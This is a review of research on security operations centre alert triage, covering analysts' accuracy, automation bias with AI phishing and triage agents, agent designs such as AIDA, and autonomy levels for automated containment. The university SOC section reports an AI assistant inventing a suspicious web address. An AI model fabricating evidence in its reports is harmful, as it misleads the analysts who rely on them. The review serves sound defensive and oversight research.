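*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a study of 12 full-time analysts at a security operations center (SOC) in the German-speaking part of Europe. In April 2025, the analysts spent half an hour judging six cases taken from real alerts, a few weeks old, on their own network. They had their usual tools but no AI. For each case, they had to decide whether there was a real security problem and explain why. Two of the cases were real security problems: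 a computer contacting a command-and-control server and a malicious script.

The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%) and skipped three. They recognised real problems 19 times out of 24 (79%) and wrongly called a harmless case real five times out of 48 (10%). These results are close to what the firm's cost estimate assumed, and they support the premise that people can tell real alerts from false ones.

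The analysts' explanations were much worse than their verdicts. Only 22 of the 72 decisions, or 31%, were both right and correctly explained. Eleven analysts rightly dismissed alerts that came from software developers' normal work, but only one could explain what had caused them. Some justified their verdict on the command-and-control case by repeating the name of the alert. Moosmann and colleagues think the analysts relied on intuition, though they accept that some may have understood a case but explained it badly in writing.

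If a verdict is poorly explained, a colleague who takes over the case or a manager who checks it cannot tell whether the verdict was informed or a guess.

Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database of the company's machines, and they had struggled to find it in the time available. Experience and confidence predicted performance poorly. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, and another finished early and felt confident without opening the alerts' detailed fields.

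The analysts had about five minutes per case and could not consult each other, so they might do better at work. But a third of the cases were real attacks, so they had far more reason to expect one than they normally do.

### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

Analysts increasingly see a machine's verdict before they form their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a verdict without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for software flaws, summarises earlier research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

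The most informative test with security analysts comes from Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, studied an AI agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or installing malware. Bono recruited 167 analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails to judge. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 to be malicious. Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

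- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and had no AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create some mistakes. Bono changed the verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious", with an explanation that suited a similar harmless email, and gave some harmless emails a false "malicious" verdict. Each analyst's queue included one mistake of each kind, so 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were right. The aware group knew these percentages. All the analysts earned more for speed and accuracy, and they scored four times as many points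 for correctly identifying a malicious email as for correctly identifying a harmless one.

Microsoft's product closes the emails that it classifies as harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono used the aware group's results to calculate how analysts would perform under this arrangement. If 11.8% of emails were malicious, as in the original set, and the agent made no mistakes, analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If 20% were malicious and the agent was right about only 80% of them, analysts would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from having fewer emails to read, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

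Accuracy also improved with the error-free agent. The share of attacks found rose from 79% to 88%, and precision rose from 42% to 100%. Precision was certain to be perfect because the agent had already removed every harmless email that an analyst could have flagged. With the less accurate agent, analysts found 70% of attacks, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance.

Bono also measured how the aware group judged all 25 emails, including those the agent had called harmless. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its column shows how people judged the same kinds of email without them.

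| Agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | Control group | Aware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Malicious", correct** | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| **"Malicious", wrong** | Malicious | 48% | 54% |
| **"Not malicious", correct** | Harmless | 65% | 86% |
| **"Not malicious", wrong** | Harmless | 17% | 46% |

A "malicious" verdict made little difference to the analysts' decisions, and they spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group did. They were much less careful after a "not malicious" verdict. When that verdict was wrong, 46% of them (about 26 of 56) missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group (about nine of 52). Each analyst saw only one such email.

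Bono concludes that people should not review "not malicious" verdicts at all, because reviewers will usually agree with the agent and could spend the time on emails that are more likely to be attacks.

### Whether to review what the agent dismisses

The same figures suggest that a SOC could instead keep the reviewers and hide the agent's verdict from them. Analysts who did not see the verdict caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed, so the evidence was available to them.

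Suppose the agent dismisses 1,000 emails and 50 of them are attacks, the same proportion as in the trial. If analysts performed as they did there, the choices would compare as follows:

| Review of the 1,000 emails | Attacks found | Harmless emails flagged | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **With the verdict visible** | 27 | About 130 | 30 hours |
| **With the verdict hidden** | 41 | About 330 | 40 hours |

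(Bono's table gives the times per email in seconds, but they match the totals only if they are minutes.)

Finding 27 attacks in 30 hours is a substantial benefit, even with the verdict visible, but it depends on one in 20 dismissed emails being an attack. If only one in 100,000 were, analysts would have to spend 3,000 hours and flag 14,000 harmless emails for a roughly even chance of finding it. That could still be worthwhile if the attack would cost $5 million, but most phishing emails do far less harm.

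When an agent detects more attacks, fewer are left for people to find. The agent in *SIR-Bench* caught 461 of 475 real attacks (97%), well above the 85–90% the paper reports for tier 2 analysts. It also flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases, so people would still have many false alarms to correct. The comparison with analysts is less certain because the paper's only stated source for the human figures is "SOC operational data".

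The trial also suggests that the agent's verdict changed the analysts' caution more than their ability. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case with a quantity called d′:

> d′ = z(share of attacks called malicious) − z(share of harmless cases called malicious)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. d′ is z(0.83) − z(0.35), or about 1.3, for the control group and z(0.54) − z(0.14), or about 1.2, for the aware group. The two groups were almost equally good at telling attacks from harmless emails, but the aware group needed more evidence before contradicting the agent.

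That was partly a sensible response to the scoring. Under Chowdhury and Tanvir's rule for escalating alerts, the four-to-one scoring made it worth calling an email malicious only if the chance of an attack was above 20%, and the analysts knew that just 5% of the "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. At the example firm's cost ratio of 100,000 to one, they should act on much weaker suspicions, but it is unknown whether they would.

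Microsoft was testing its own product, and phishing is a narrow task in which most of the evidence fits in one folder. The analysts did not know Microsoft's business, which may be why the control group flagged a third of the harmless emails. The constructed mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than real ones. One email in five was malicious. Bono argues that this does not affect the productivity results because the calculation adjusts for it, but the calculation assumes that analysts would judge each email the same way if attacks were much rarer.

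### Live alerts and wider evidence

Analysts in a working SOC also questioned an AI's verdict more when it judged a case suspicious than when it judged it benign. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university SOC. The assistant gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the report that an analyst files when closing the case. Between April and July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 live cases they chose. The assistant classified each case as benign, uncertain or malicious, and the analysts made the final decision.

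| Assistant's verdict | Cases | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | 38 | – | 0 |
| **Uncertain** | 40 | 26 | 2 |
| **Malicious** | 30 | 8 | – |

The analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Nobody independently checked whether these verdicts were correct, so the table can't show whether the analysts let any attacks through.

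Analysts clearly made some of the changes using knowledge that the assistant lacked. Of the 26 uncertain cases that they closed as benign, 15 involved the same alert about a tunnelling service, which lets outsiders reach a computer through an intermediary. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, but none of the assistant's tools recorded this. In another case, the assistant reported malware on a computer because the alert included a reference link to a description of it. An analyst discovered that the assistant had invented a suspicious web address, but only after asking where it came from.

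In 26 cases, analysts deleted the assistant's expressions of doubt before filing the report. A colleague who later reads the report cannot tell that the evidence was uncertain.

In research outside SOCs, nine studies found automation bias and four did not, according to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). Many of the positive results came from paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks from their own jobs showed much weaker bias or none. But many of Bono's participants, who were professional analysts paid to do a realistic task, still followed the wrong "not malicious" verdicts, so expertise does not reliably protect against the bias.

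Training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public did. After adjustment for age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI, their odds of following it were about 60% lower. The comparison covers only easy identification tasks, and people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

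### When real attacks are rare

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Someone who has looked at hundreds of harmless cases expects the next one to be harmless too, so they need stronger evidence to decide otherwise. This can happen even when the AI system gives no verdict.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested whether more false alerts make people worse at triage. They recruited volunteers through a university's computing courses, mailing lists and IT security office, and analysed the results of 51. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated "impossible travel" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. The cause could be a thief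 with a stolen password or a harmless program that disguises the user's location.

One group got 25 real and 25 false alerts. The other got 7 real and 43 false alerts, so 86% were false. The participants did not know these proportions and got no feedback on their decisions.

| | 50% false alerts | 86% false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **Real alerts escalated (median)** | 83% | 86% |
| **Real alerts escalated (mean)** | 78% | 69% |
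| **Escalated alerts that were real (median)** | 80% | 33% |
| **Correct decisions (median)** | 74% | 76% |
| **Time for all the alerts (median)** | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

A person's precision, like a detector's, falls when real alerts become rarer, even if the person's skill does not change. Suppose an analyst escalates 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones. With 25 of each, the analyst would average 20 correct escalations and five wrong ones, a precision of 80%. With seven real alerts and 43 false ones, the same analyst would average 5.6 correct escalations and 8.6 wrong ones, a precision of 39%. Most of the fall from 80% to 33% that Layman and Roden emphasise therefore needs no psychological explanation, and the share of correct decisions in their experiment hardly changed.

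The experiment found no statistically significant difference in the share of real alerts that people escalated. It could easily have missed a difference, because each person in the second group saw only seven real alerts. The extra time is a clearer result, although false alerts may take longer to check than real ones.

In an earlier experiment with lower attack rates, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, where 20%, 5% or 1% of the emails were attacks. The attacks succeeded significantly more often at 1%. According to Layman and Roden, people's ability to detect attacks declined logarithmically as the attacks became rarer. On such a curve, a fall in the attack rate from 20% to 2% reduces detection by as much as a fall from 2% to 0.2%.

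About 0.025% of alerts at the example firm are real, a rate 40 times lower than the lowest in that experiment, 1%. If the curve continued that far, accuracy would fall more between 1% and 0.025% than it did between 20% and 1%. The curve must level off eventually, because detection cannot fall below 0%, and testing it at 0.025% would require each person to judge about 4,000 alerts to see one attack. The 80% assumed in the cost estimate comes from settings where attacks were much more common, so it is probably too high for this firm.

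### Alert fatigue and the Target breach

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and judgement that comes from dealing with too many alerts, most of them false. Ndichu and colleagues measure one part of it by comparing an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift, Q(0), with accuracy after t hours:

> loss of decision quality = Q(0) − Q(t)

They also describe overloaded analysts who suppress whole categories of alert, and others who skim the list for high severity scores or trust those scores too much. An intruder whose activity gets a low score can then go unnoticed. The evidence that accuracy falls during a shift comes mainly from interviews with analysts. Layman and Roden's two groups reported similar effort and frustration, but the task took at most half an hour.

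There is evidence that many security operations centres (SOCs) have too few people. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which two thirds of SOC teams could not keep up, and reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. The SANS Institute, the training organisation that published the paper, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. This calculation is correct for eight-hour shifts without breaks, but no SOC would need to spend ten minutes on every alert. The company TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which argues for combining AI with human analysts.

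Security companies cite the 2013 breach at the US retailer Target as a case of alert fatigue, as Vectra AI does in *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity*. Staff of the US Senate's Commerce Committee published a report on the breach in 2014, drawing largely on press accounts. The attackers got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor and put malware on the shops' tills. Target's detection software raised alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed tools to export the stolen data, and again on 2 December. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, monitoring staff in Bangalore saw the alerts and told Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that feature off.

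The attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million people from Target. The company began to understand what had happened only after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

Target said at the time that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. It also said its systems logged a vast number of technical events every week, so fatigue may have contributed, but the failure resembles the British Library's misjudgement. Extra staff to open more alerts would not necessarily have helped. Automatically deleting suspected malware might have, though this would also have deleted any legitimate program the software misidentified.

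### What improves judgement

The best-supported remedy for automation bias is to have analysts judge a case before they see the machine's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. Bono's control group shows how much analysts can catch when they never see a verdict, but analysts who judged first and then saw a different verdict from the agent might still defer to it.

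A SOC could guard against that by recording the first verdict and sending disagreements to a second analyst. In the example with 1,000 dismissed emails, the second analyst would get about 370, including 41 attacks. That raises the share of attacks from 5% to 11% but adds a lot of work. The method therefore suits a sample of alerts, or those on important machines, better than the whole queue.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. The aware group in Microsoft's trial could read a plausible explanation for each wrong verdict, and nearly half still missed the attack. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

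The form of the explanation also matters. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation of the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence level only** | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| **Short written reason** | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
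| **What would have changed the recommendation** | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| **Confidence level, with a reason on request** | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Exploring what would have changed the recommendation was more demanding for participants, and this seems to have made them think harder. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that any of the four kinds of explanation is better than none. Each person judged only four alerts with each kind. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks.

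Giving people more help does not always improve their judgment of alerts. In an experiment with an assistant called *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants classified 86.5% of alerts correctly with one version of its help and 65.4% with another. The lower figure was the same as in a condition where they apparently had no help. Some participants thought the less successful version was giving them two competing analyses and were unsure which to follow.

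Evidence that an analyst can check quickly seems more useful than a persuasive account of the AI's reasoning. In the university SOC, analysts hardly used the assistant while it reported its findings only as text, because they could not tell whether it had made them up. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the original sources. Use rose from three cases in the first month to 48% of the SOC's cases in the last four weeks, though other improvements and growing familiarity may have contributed. A screenshot shows that a result is genuine, but not that the assistant looked in the right places, so it offers little protection against a missed attack.

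Showing the relevant facts together could also help analysts who work without AI. Moosmann and colleagues recommend putting details such as a machine's role and owner directly into the alert, because their participants often failed to find information that was available. They also suggest regular exercises in which analysts must explain their verdicts.

Filtering out false alerts saves time, raises precision even if analysts are no more skilful, and makes attacks less rare among the alerts that people see. Most of the productivity gain in Microsoft's trial came from a shorter queue. But analysts never see the attacks that a filter removes, and few of the filtering tools that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed had been tested with analysts in a working SOC.

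Filtering alone is also unlikely to remove the prevalence effect. If the example firm eliminated 90% of its false alerts without losing a real one, real alerts would still make up only about 0.25% of the total, below the 1% at which Sawyer and Hancock's participants did worst.

People may also need more practice with real attacks than their work provides. Layman and Roden describe a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which one group trained on alerts of which 52% were real attacks, and another on alerts of which 12% were. When both groups were tested on alerts of which 32% were real, the group that had trained on more attacks caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. The example firm could give its analysts similar practice with seeded tests, which are harmless simulated attacks placed in the normal queue. About three a month would raise the share of alerts that look like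 real attacks to 1%.

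## Which decisions the system may take alone

Practice and clearer alerts can make a SOC's analysts more reliable, but not faster or more numerous. Many organisations therefore let software take some decisions alone. The two most obvious candidates are closing an alert and isolating a computer. Users soon report a wrongly isolated computer, so someone can reverse the mistake, but wrongly closed alerts can accumulate unnoticed for years.

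Closing harmless alerts automatically mainly saves analysts' time, since these alerts do no damage while they wait for review. The main benefit of automatic containment is speed, because the longer an intruder has access, the more damage they can do.

### How triage agents close alerts

A triage agent is a language model that can search an organisation's security records before it closes or escalates an alert. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which scores a fixed set of features, the agent chooses what to look up next. If a web server produces an unusual number of errors, the agent might search for other alerts from that server, look up the outside address that caused the errors, and check how often such errors occur on a normal day. It then gives a verdict with its reasons.

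Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested how well this works. They evaluated five common agent designs and then built their own, AIDA. All six used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. Each agent received 1,247 alerts one at a time, 225 of them from the attack, and had to find the surrounding evidence itself.

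| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct-Prompt** | Makes up to three searches and decides | 40% |
| **Self-Consistency** | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 54% |
| **Chain-of-Verification** | Decides, then writes and answers questions to check itself | 70% |
| **AIDA** | One agent investigates, another challenges it, a third decides | 3% |

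The other two designs fell between Direct-Prompt and Chain-of-Verification. Direct-Prompt was the best of the five common designs, although it processed less than a sixth as much text as Chain-of-Verification.

The agents' records show that they missed so many attacks because they often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, although a search for the wrong address or hour also finds nothing. ReAct, a design that bases each search on the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across the five designs, agents closed 211 alerts wrongly and 937 correctly for this reason. Because most alerts are harmless, an agent that works this way can look accurate overall.

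When agents reviewed their own work using Self-Refine, they corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, usually without finding new evidence. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again.

AIDA addresses each of these problems. Its first agent plans the searches, and an ordinary program runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The first agent then gives a verdict that cites the evidence. A second agent receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third agent then closes the alert, escalates it or orders another round of searches. It may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation has been thorough enough. AIDA made about twice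 as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

The 3% figure mostly reflects scanning, which is noisy and fairly easy to recognise. Two kinds of scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA caught 217 of them. Of the other five, it missed all three from another kind of scan and one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but an intruder with administrator rights is much closer to a severe breach than one who is still scanning.

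It is also unclear how much the debate between agents helps. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent alone did nearly as well as all three, and the difference could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more, with AIDA's F1 score ranging from 0.098 to 0.952 across five open-weight models. In a second recorded attack, AIDA missed one of 20 real alerts because it searched for a web address that appeared only once. All three agents accepted the incomplete evidence, so they failed together, as two layers of defence can. GPT-4.1 is now far behind the best models, and new agents would probably make fewer mistakes than the five common designs did.

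*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divided the work differently and used investigations from real SOCs. One agent assigns the alert to one or more of seven procedures, such as checking a new user account. Other agents carry out the checks, and a final agent writes the report. If any procedure finds a reason to escalate, the alert goes to a person. The reported false positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. The paper gives no detection rate, so it doesn't show how many attacks the system would close. Its definition of the false positive rate is also ambiguous and, read literally, would count wrongly closed alerts. Several of the researchers work for the security company Fluency Security.

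Smaller tests provide very little evidence of an agent's reliability. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect scores for an agent on six invented alerts, four of which needed escalating. An agent that missed half of all attacks would still catch all four about once in 16 attempts.

For the example firm, an agent that closed nearly all the harmless alerts would save about $180,000 a year in analysts' time. Each percentage point of real attacks that it wrongly closed would cost about $36,000, because analysts would have caught 80% of them. So the agent is worth using only if it closes less than about 5% of real attacks. AIDA's rate of 3.1% is below that limit, but it is based on only 225 attack alerts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.3%. The range should be even wider, because the alerts all came from one attack.

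If severe breaches came once in ten years instead of once a year, the limit would rise to about 50%, and even Direct-Prompt would save money. When breaches are rarer, a worse agent can still pay for itself, and the firm will take longer to discover how bad it is.

A cautious firm could let the agent close only alerts with a known harmless explanation, such as scans by a company hired to test the firm's security. It could also keep the evidence and automatically reopen a closed alert if the same computer triggers another.

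### How fast containment has to be

An intruder usually enters a network through one computer and then moves to others. The time between entry and the first such move is called breakout time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest was 27 seconds. According to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026), intruders were 65% faster than the year before, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. In one intrusion, the attacker began stealing data within four minutes of entry. CrowdStrike links the acceleration to attackers' use of AI. The company sells fast detection and response, and its figures cover only the intrusions it observed.

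Good measurements of how long analysts take are harder to find. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) describes an old industry target of one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to fix the problem, but SOCs may have been much slower in practice. The other human times in this table come from an economic model and a simulation described earlier.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
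| 13 seconds | AIDA judges an alert (average) |
| 27 seconds | The fastest intruder reaches a second computer |
| 2.5 minutes | CORTEX judges an alert (median) |
| 4 minutes | Data theft begins in one intrusion |
| 10 to 60 minutes | An analyst investigates an alert (assumed in the economic model) |
| 29 minutes | The average intruder reaches a second computer |
| 29 minutes | Containment when people review every alert (median in the simulation) |

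Human approval can prevent a particular harm only if:

> time to detect + time in the queue + time to review < time until the harm

Suppose a detector takes one minute to raise an alert, the alert waits in a queue for 15 minutes, and an analyst takes ten minutes to review it. The approval comes after 26 minutes, just before the average breakout but 22 minutes after the data theft began in CrowdStrike's fast case. The wait in the queue is often the easiest part to shorten, but at night there may be nobody to review the alert. Automatic containment can also be late. The British Library's software applied its block 49 minutes after the intruders had begun to move around, when they had already spread beyond one machine.

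Many intrusions are also faster than the 29-minute average. If breakout times followed an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the chance that an intruder was still on the first computer after t minutes would be e^(−t/29), or 71% after ten minutes, 36% after 30 and 13% after an hour. An analyst who recognises 80% of attacks but takes 30 minutes would then contain only 28% of all attacks before the intruder moved on.

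Late containment can still be valuable, since the thefts at the British Library and Equifax left days or weeks in which to act. Waiting for approval defeats the purpose of containment when it is meant to keep an intruder on one machine or to stop files being copied or encrypted within minutes. Waiting does much less harm when the damage builds up over weeks.

If every intruder who reached a second computer cost the example firm the full $5 million, automatic containment would be the cheapest policy whenever a wrong isolation cost less than about $930. The limit was $297 when the calculation ignored delay. The right figure is probably between the two, since many intruders who reach a second computer can still be caught.

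### Ghanem's levels and criteria

Ghanem proposes a way to decide how much freedom software should have with each kind of action. It starts with five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| **L0: manual** | Supplies information at most | Carry out the action |
| **L1: advisory** | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| **L2: approved** | Prepares the action and waits | Approve each action |
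| **L3: bounded** | Acts within limits | Set the limits, monitor, stop actions and check a sample |
| **L4: full** | Acts | Find out afterwards, or not at all |

L2 corresponds to human-in-the-loop, L3 to human-over-the-loop and L4 to human-out-of-the-loop. At L2, Ghanem wants people to form their own view before seeing the software's recommendation.

Five criteria determine the highest level an action may have:

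- **Consequence** is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether people can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion, because an error that can be undone is only a cost.
- **Time-criticality** compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs. If the first is shorter, approval will come too late.
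- **Verifiability** is whether something independent of the software can check the decision. A fixed test is best. A second AI model counts only if measurements show that it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes.
- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the decision, or whether the action changes the defences themselves.

An action qualifies for L4 only if it is easy to reverse, does little harm, is easy to verify and has little exposure to attackers. L3 is for urgent actions that are either reversible or verifiable, and for actions that fail just one L4 condition. L2 is for harmful or irreversible actions when there is time to ask. L1 is for actions that are hard to verify and either harmful or exposed to attackers.

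These rules can conflict. An urgent, reversible isolation based on logs that the intruder could have manipulated fits both L3 and L1. Ghanem's examples suggest that reversibility should usually prevail. Each organisation also decides what counts as high or low, so two hospitals could apply the same rules and reach different answers. The framework is an argument based on other people's research, and Ghanem reports no experiment with it.

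### Four actions under the criteria

Ghanem rates the first action in this table by name. The other ratings follow from the criteria and from Ghanem's treatment of similar actions.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Harm if wrong | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block an address, with automatic expiry** | Yes, it ends by itself | Usually small | L3 |
| **Isolate a laptop** | Yes, if restoration works | Usually small | L3 |
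| **Shut down a hospital or factory server** | The server, but not the harm | Possibly severe | L2 |
| **Change the detector's threshold** | The setting, but not the missed attacks | Possibly severe | People decide |

A block that expires after an hour limits the damage from a mistake even if nobody notices it. But one address can serve a whole office, and an attacker may be able to get a business partner blocked by forging traffic that appears to come from it. A sensible system therefore limits the number of blocks and exempts essential addresses. Expiry also lets a real intruder back in unless someone extends the block, as the British Library's manager did.

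When the system isolates a laptop, one person loses some working time. Ghanem allows L3 for isolating a machine in daily use only if the organisation has tested automatic restoration, and L2 otherwise. The rating should depend on what the machine does, so a laptop that controls laboratory equipment should have the same rating as an important server. The software therefore needs an accurate record of each machine's role.

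Shutting down a hospital's records server could delay treatment, and restarting the server would not undo the delay. L2 works if there is time to ask a person. If an intruder is already encrypting the files, there may not be enough time. Ghanem's rule then bars the software from shutting down the server, and a person would act too late. The hospital could therefore prepare a less drastic action for the software, such as cutting the server's internet connection and disabling the suspicious account, while ward staff continue to use the records. If the hospital also had a standby server and regularly tested the switch to it, a shutdown might qualify for L3.

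Factories need separate treatment, because stopping a computer that controls machinery can itself be dangerous. Ghanem leaves such systems out, but Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) cover them in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a study of critical infrastructure. They accept full automation where people are physically too slow, as in balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, if separate safeguards protect the system. They want human approval for restoring or reconfiguring a service, because mistakes could cause major physical harm. For crises such as cyber-warfare, they add a mode called human-in-command, in which the AI works within goals and limits set by people. A factory that followed this advice would rely on an independent safety system to stop its machines, and would not let the detector switch off their controller.

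If the detector's threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the detector stops raising alerts for anything that scores in between. This looks like the mildest of the four actions because anyone can change the threshold back, but nobody can recover the alerts missed in the meantime. If the software adjusts its own threshold, an attacker could produce harmless but unusual activity until the software raises the threshold to reduce false alarms. Ghanem counts thresholds among the parts of the defence that attackers would want to influence, and always requires a person to decide before anyone retrains a detector or disables a control. The software can still recommend a new threshold and estimate its effects.

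The right autonomy level for closing an alert is less clear. Ghanem assigns L4 to software that ranks alerts or removes duplicates, because neither action affects the network, and considers alert triage in general ready for more autonomy. But wrongly closing an alert can lead to a severe breach, the intruder may have influenced the evidence, and there is often no independent way to check the decision. Under Ghanem's own rules, these conditions point to L1. When an alert has a known harmless cause, the decision to close it is easier to verify and could have a higher level.

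### Limits set in advance

L3 depends on what Ghanem calls an action envelope, a set of limits that a named person authorises beforehand. For isolating laptops, the example firm might choose these:

- The software may isolate only ordinary office laptops on an approved list.
- It must tell the analyst on duty, who can release the laptop at once.
- It must release the laptop after four hours unless an analyst extends the isolation.
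- It may isolate at most five laptops an hour, and must then stop and call someone.

A manager approves these limits once, after careful thought, so nobody has to approve each isolation overnight. This moves the system from human-in-the-loop to human-over-the-loop. The limits also cap the cost of a malfunction. At $2,000 for each wrong isolation, the firm could lose at most $10,000 an hour, or $80,000 in an unattended eight-hour night. The drawback is that an intruder who reached 50 laptops at once would still control most of them until someone answered the call.

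Ghanem divides the human work among three roles. An operator approves or performs individual actions, a supervisor monitors the software and adjusts its limits, and an accountable owner sets the policy and answers for the results. If the SOC needs to automate more, the owner should widen the limits openly and in their own name, rather than leave analysts to quietly approve requests faster and faster.

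One objection is that supervisors stop paying attention. Ghanem cites research in which people supervising a usually reliable system stopped checking it properly. This happened even to experts, and training did not solve the problem. Reliable automation also gives people little practice, so they are least prepared when a difficult case arrives. Human-over-the-loop supervision could then become human-out-of-the-loop without anyone choosing this.

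Ghanem replies that approval also becomes less reliable over time, because a person who must approve hundreds of actions a day will start to approve them automatically. Checking a sample of actions carefully may therefore catch more mistakes, a prediction that Ghanem proposes to test. Ghanem also recommends regular practice without the software, deliberately planted faults, and drills in stopping the system.

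Good limits on the system work even when nobody is paying attention. If the supervisor falls asleep, an isolated laptop still reconnects after four hours, and the software still stops after five isolations. These limits work well for containment because they restrict the harm from a mistake. They work much less well for closing alerts, because a time limit does not bring back an attack that the software has dismissed. Showing people the software's verdicts is not enough to catch these mistakes, since nearly half the analysts in Microsoft's trial accepted a wrong "not malicious" verdict.

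### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike caused enormous disruption by sending a faulty update to its detection software on Windows computers. The update contained data that the software could not handle, and because the software runs deep inside the operating system, its failure crashed Windows too. The crashes did not result from the software mistaking harmless activity for an attack.

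CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many by hand.

CrowdStrike's update caused harm because it reached so many computers before anyone could react. It would have seemed reversible to someone who considered only whether the company could withdraw it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases.

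Automatic containment carries a similar risk. A bad rule that matched a normal Windows file could isolate every computer in a company within minutes, even though each isolation would look small and reversible. A cap on the number of isolations would prevent this. Delaying updates briefly for most customers is also worthwhile to avoid another outage on this scale, even though fast updates help security companies keep up with attackers.

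### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to intervene, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not ban fully automated operation, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out. Article 14 applies to an intrusion detector only if it counts as high-risk, and most detectors probably do not.

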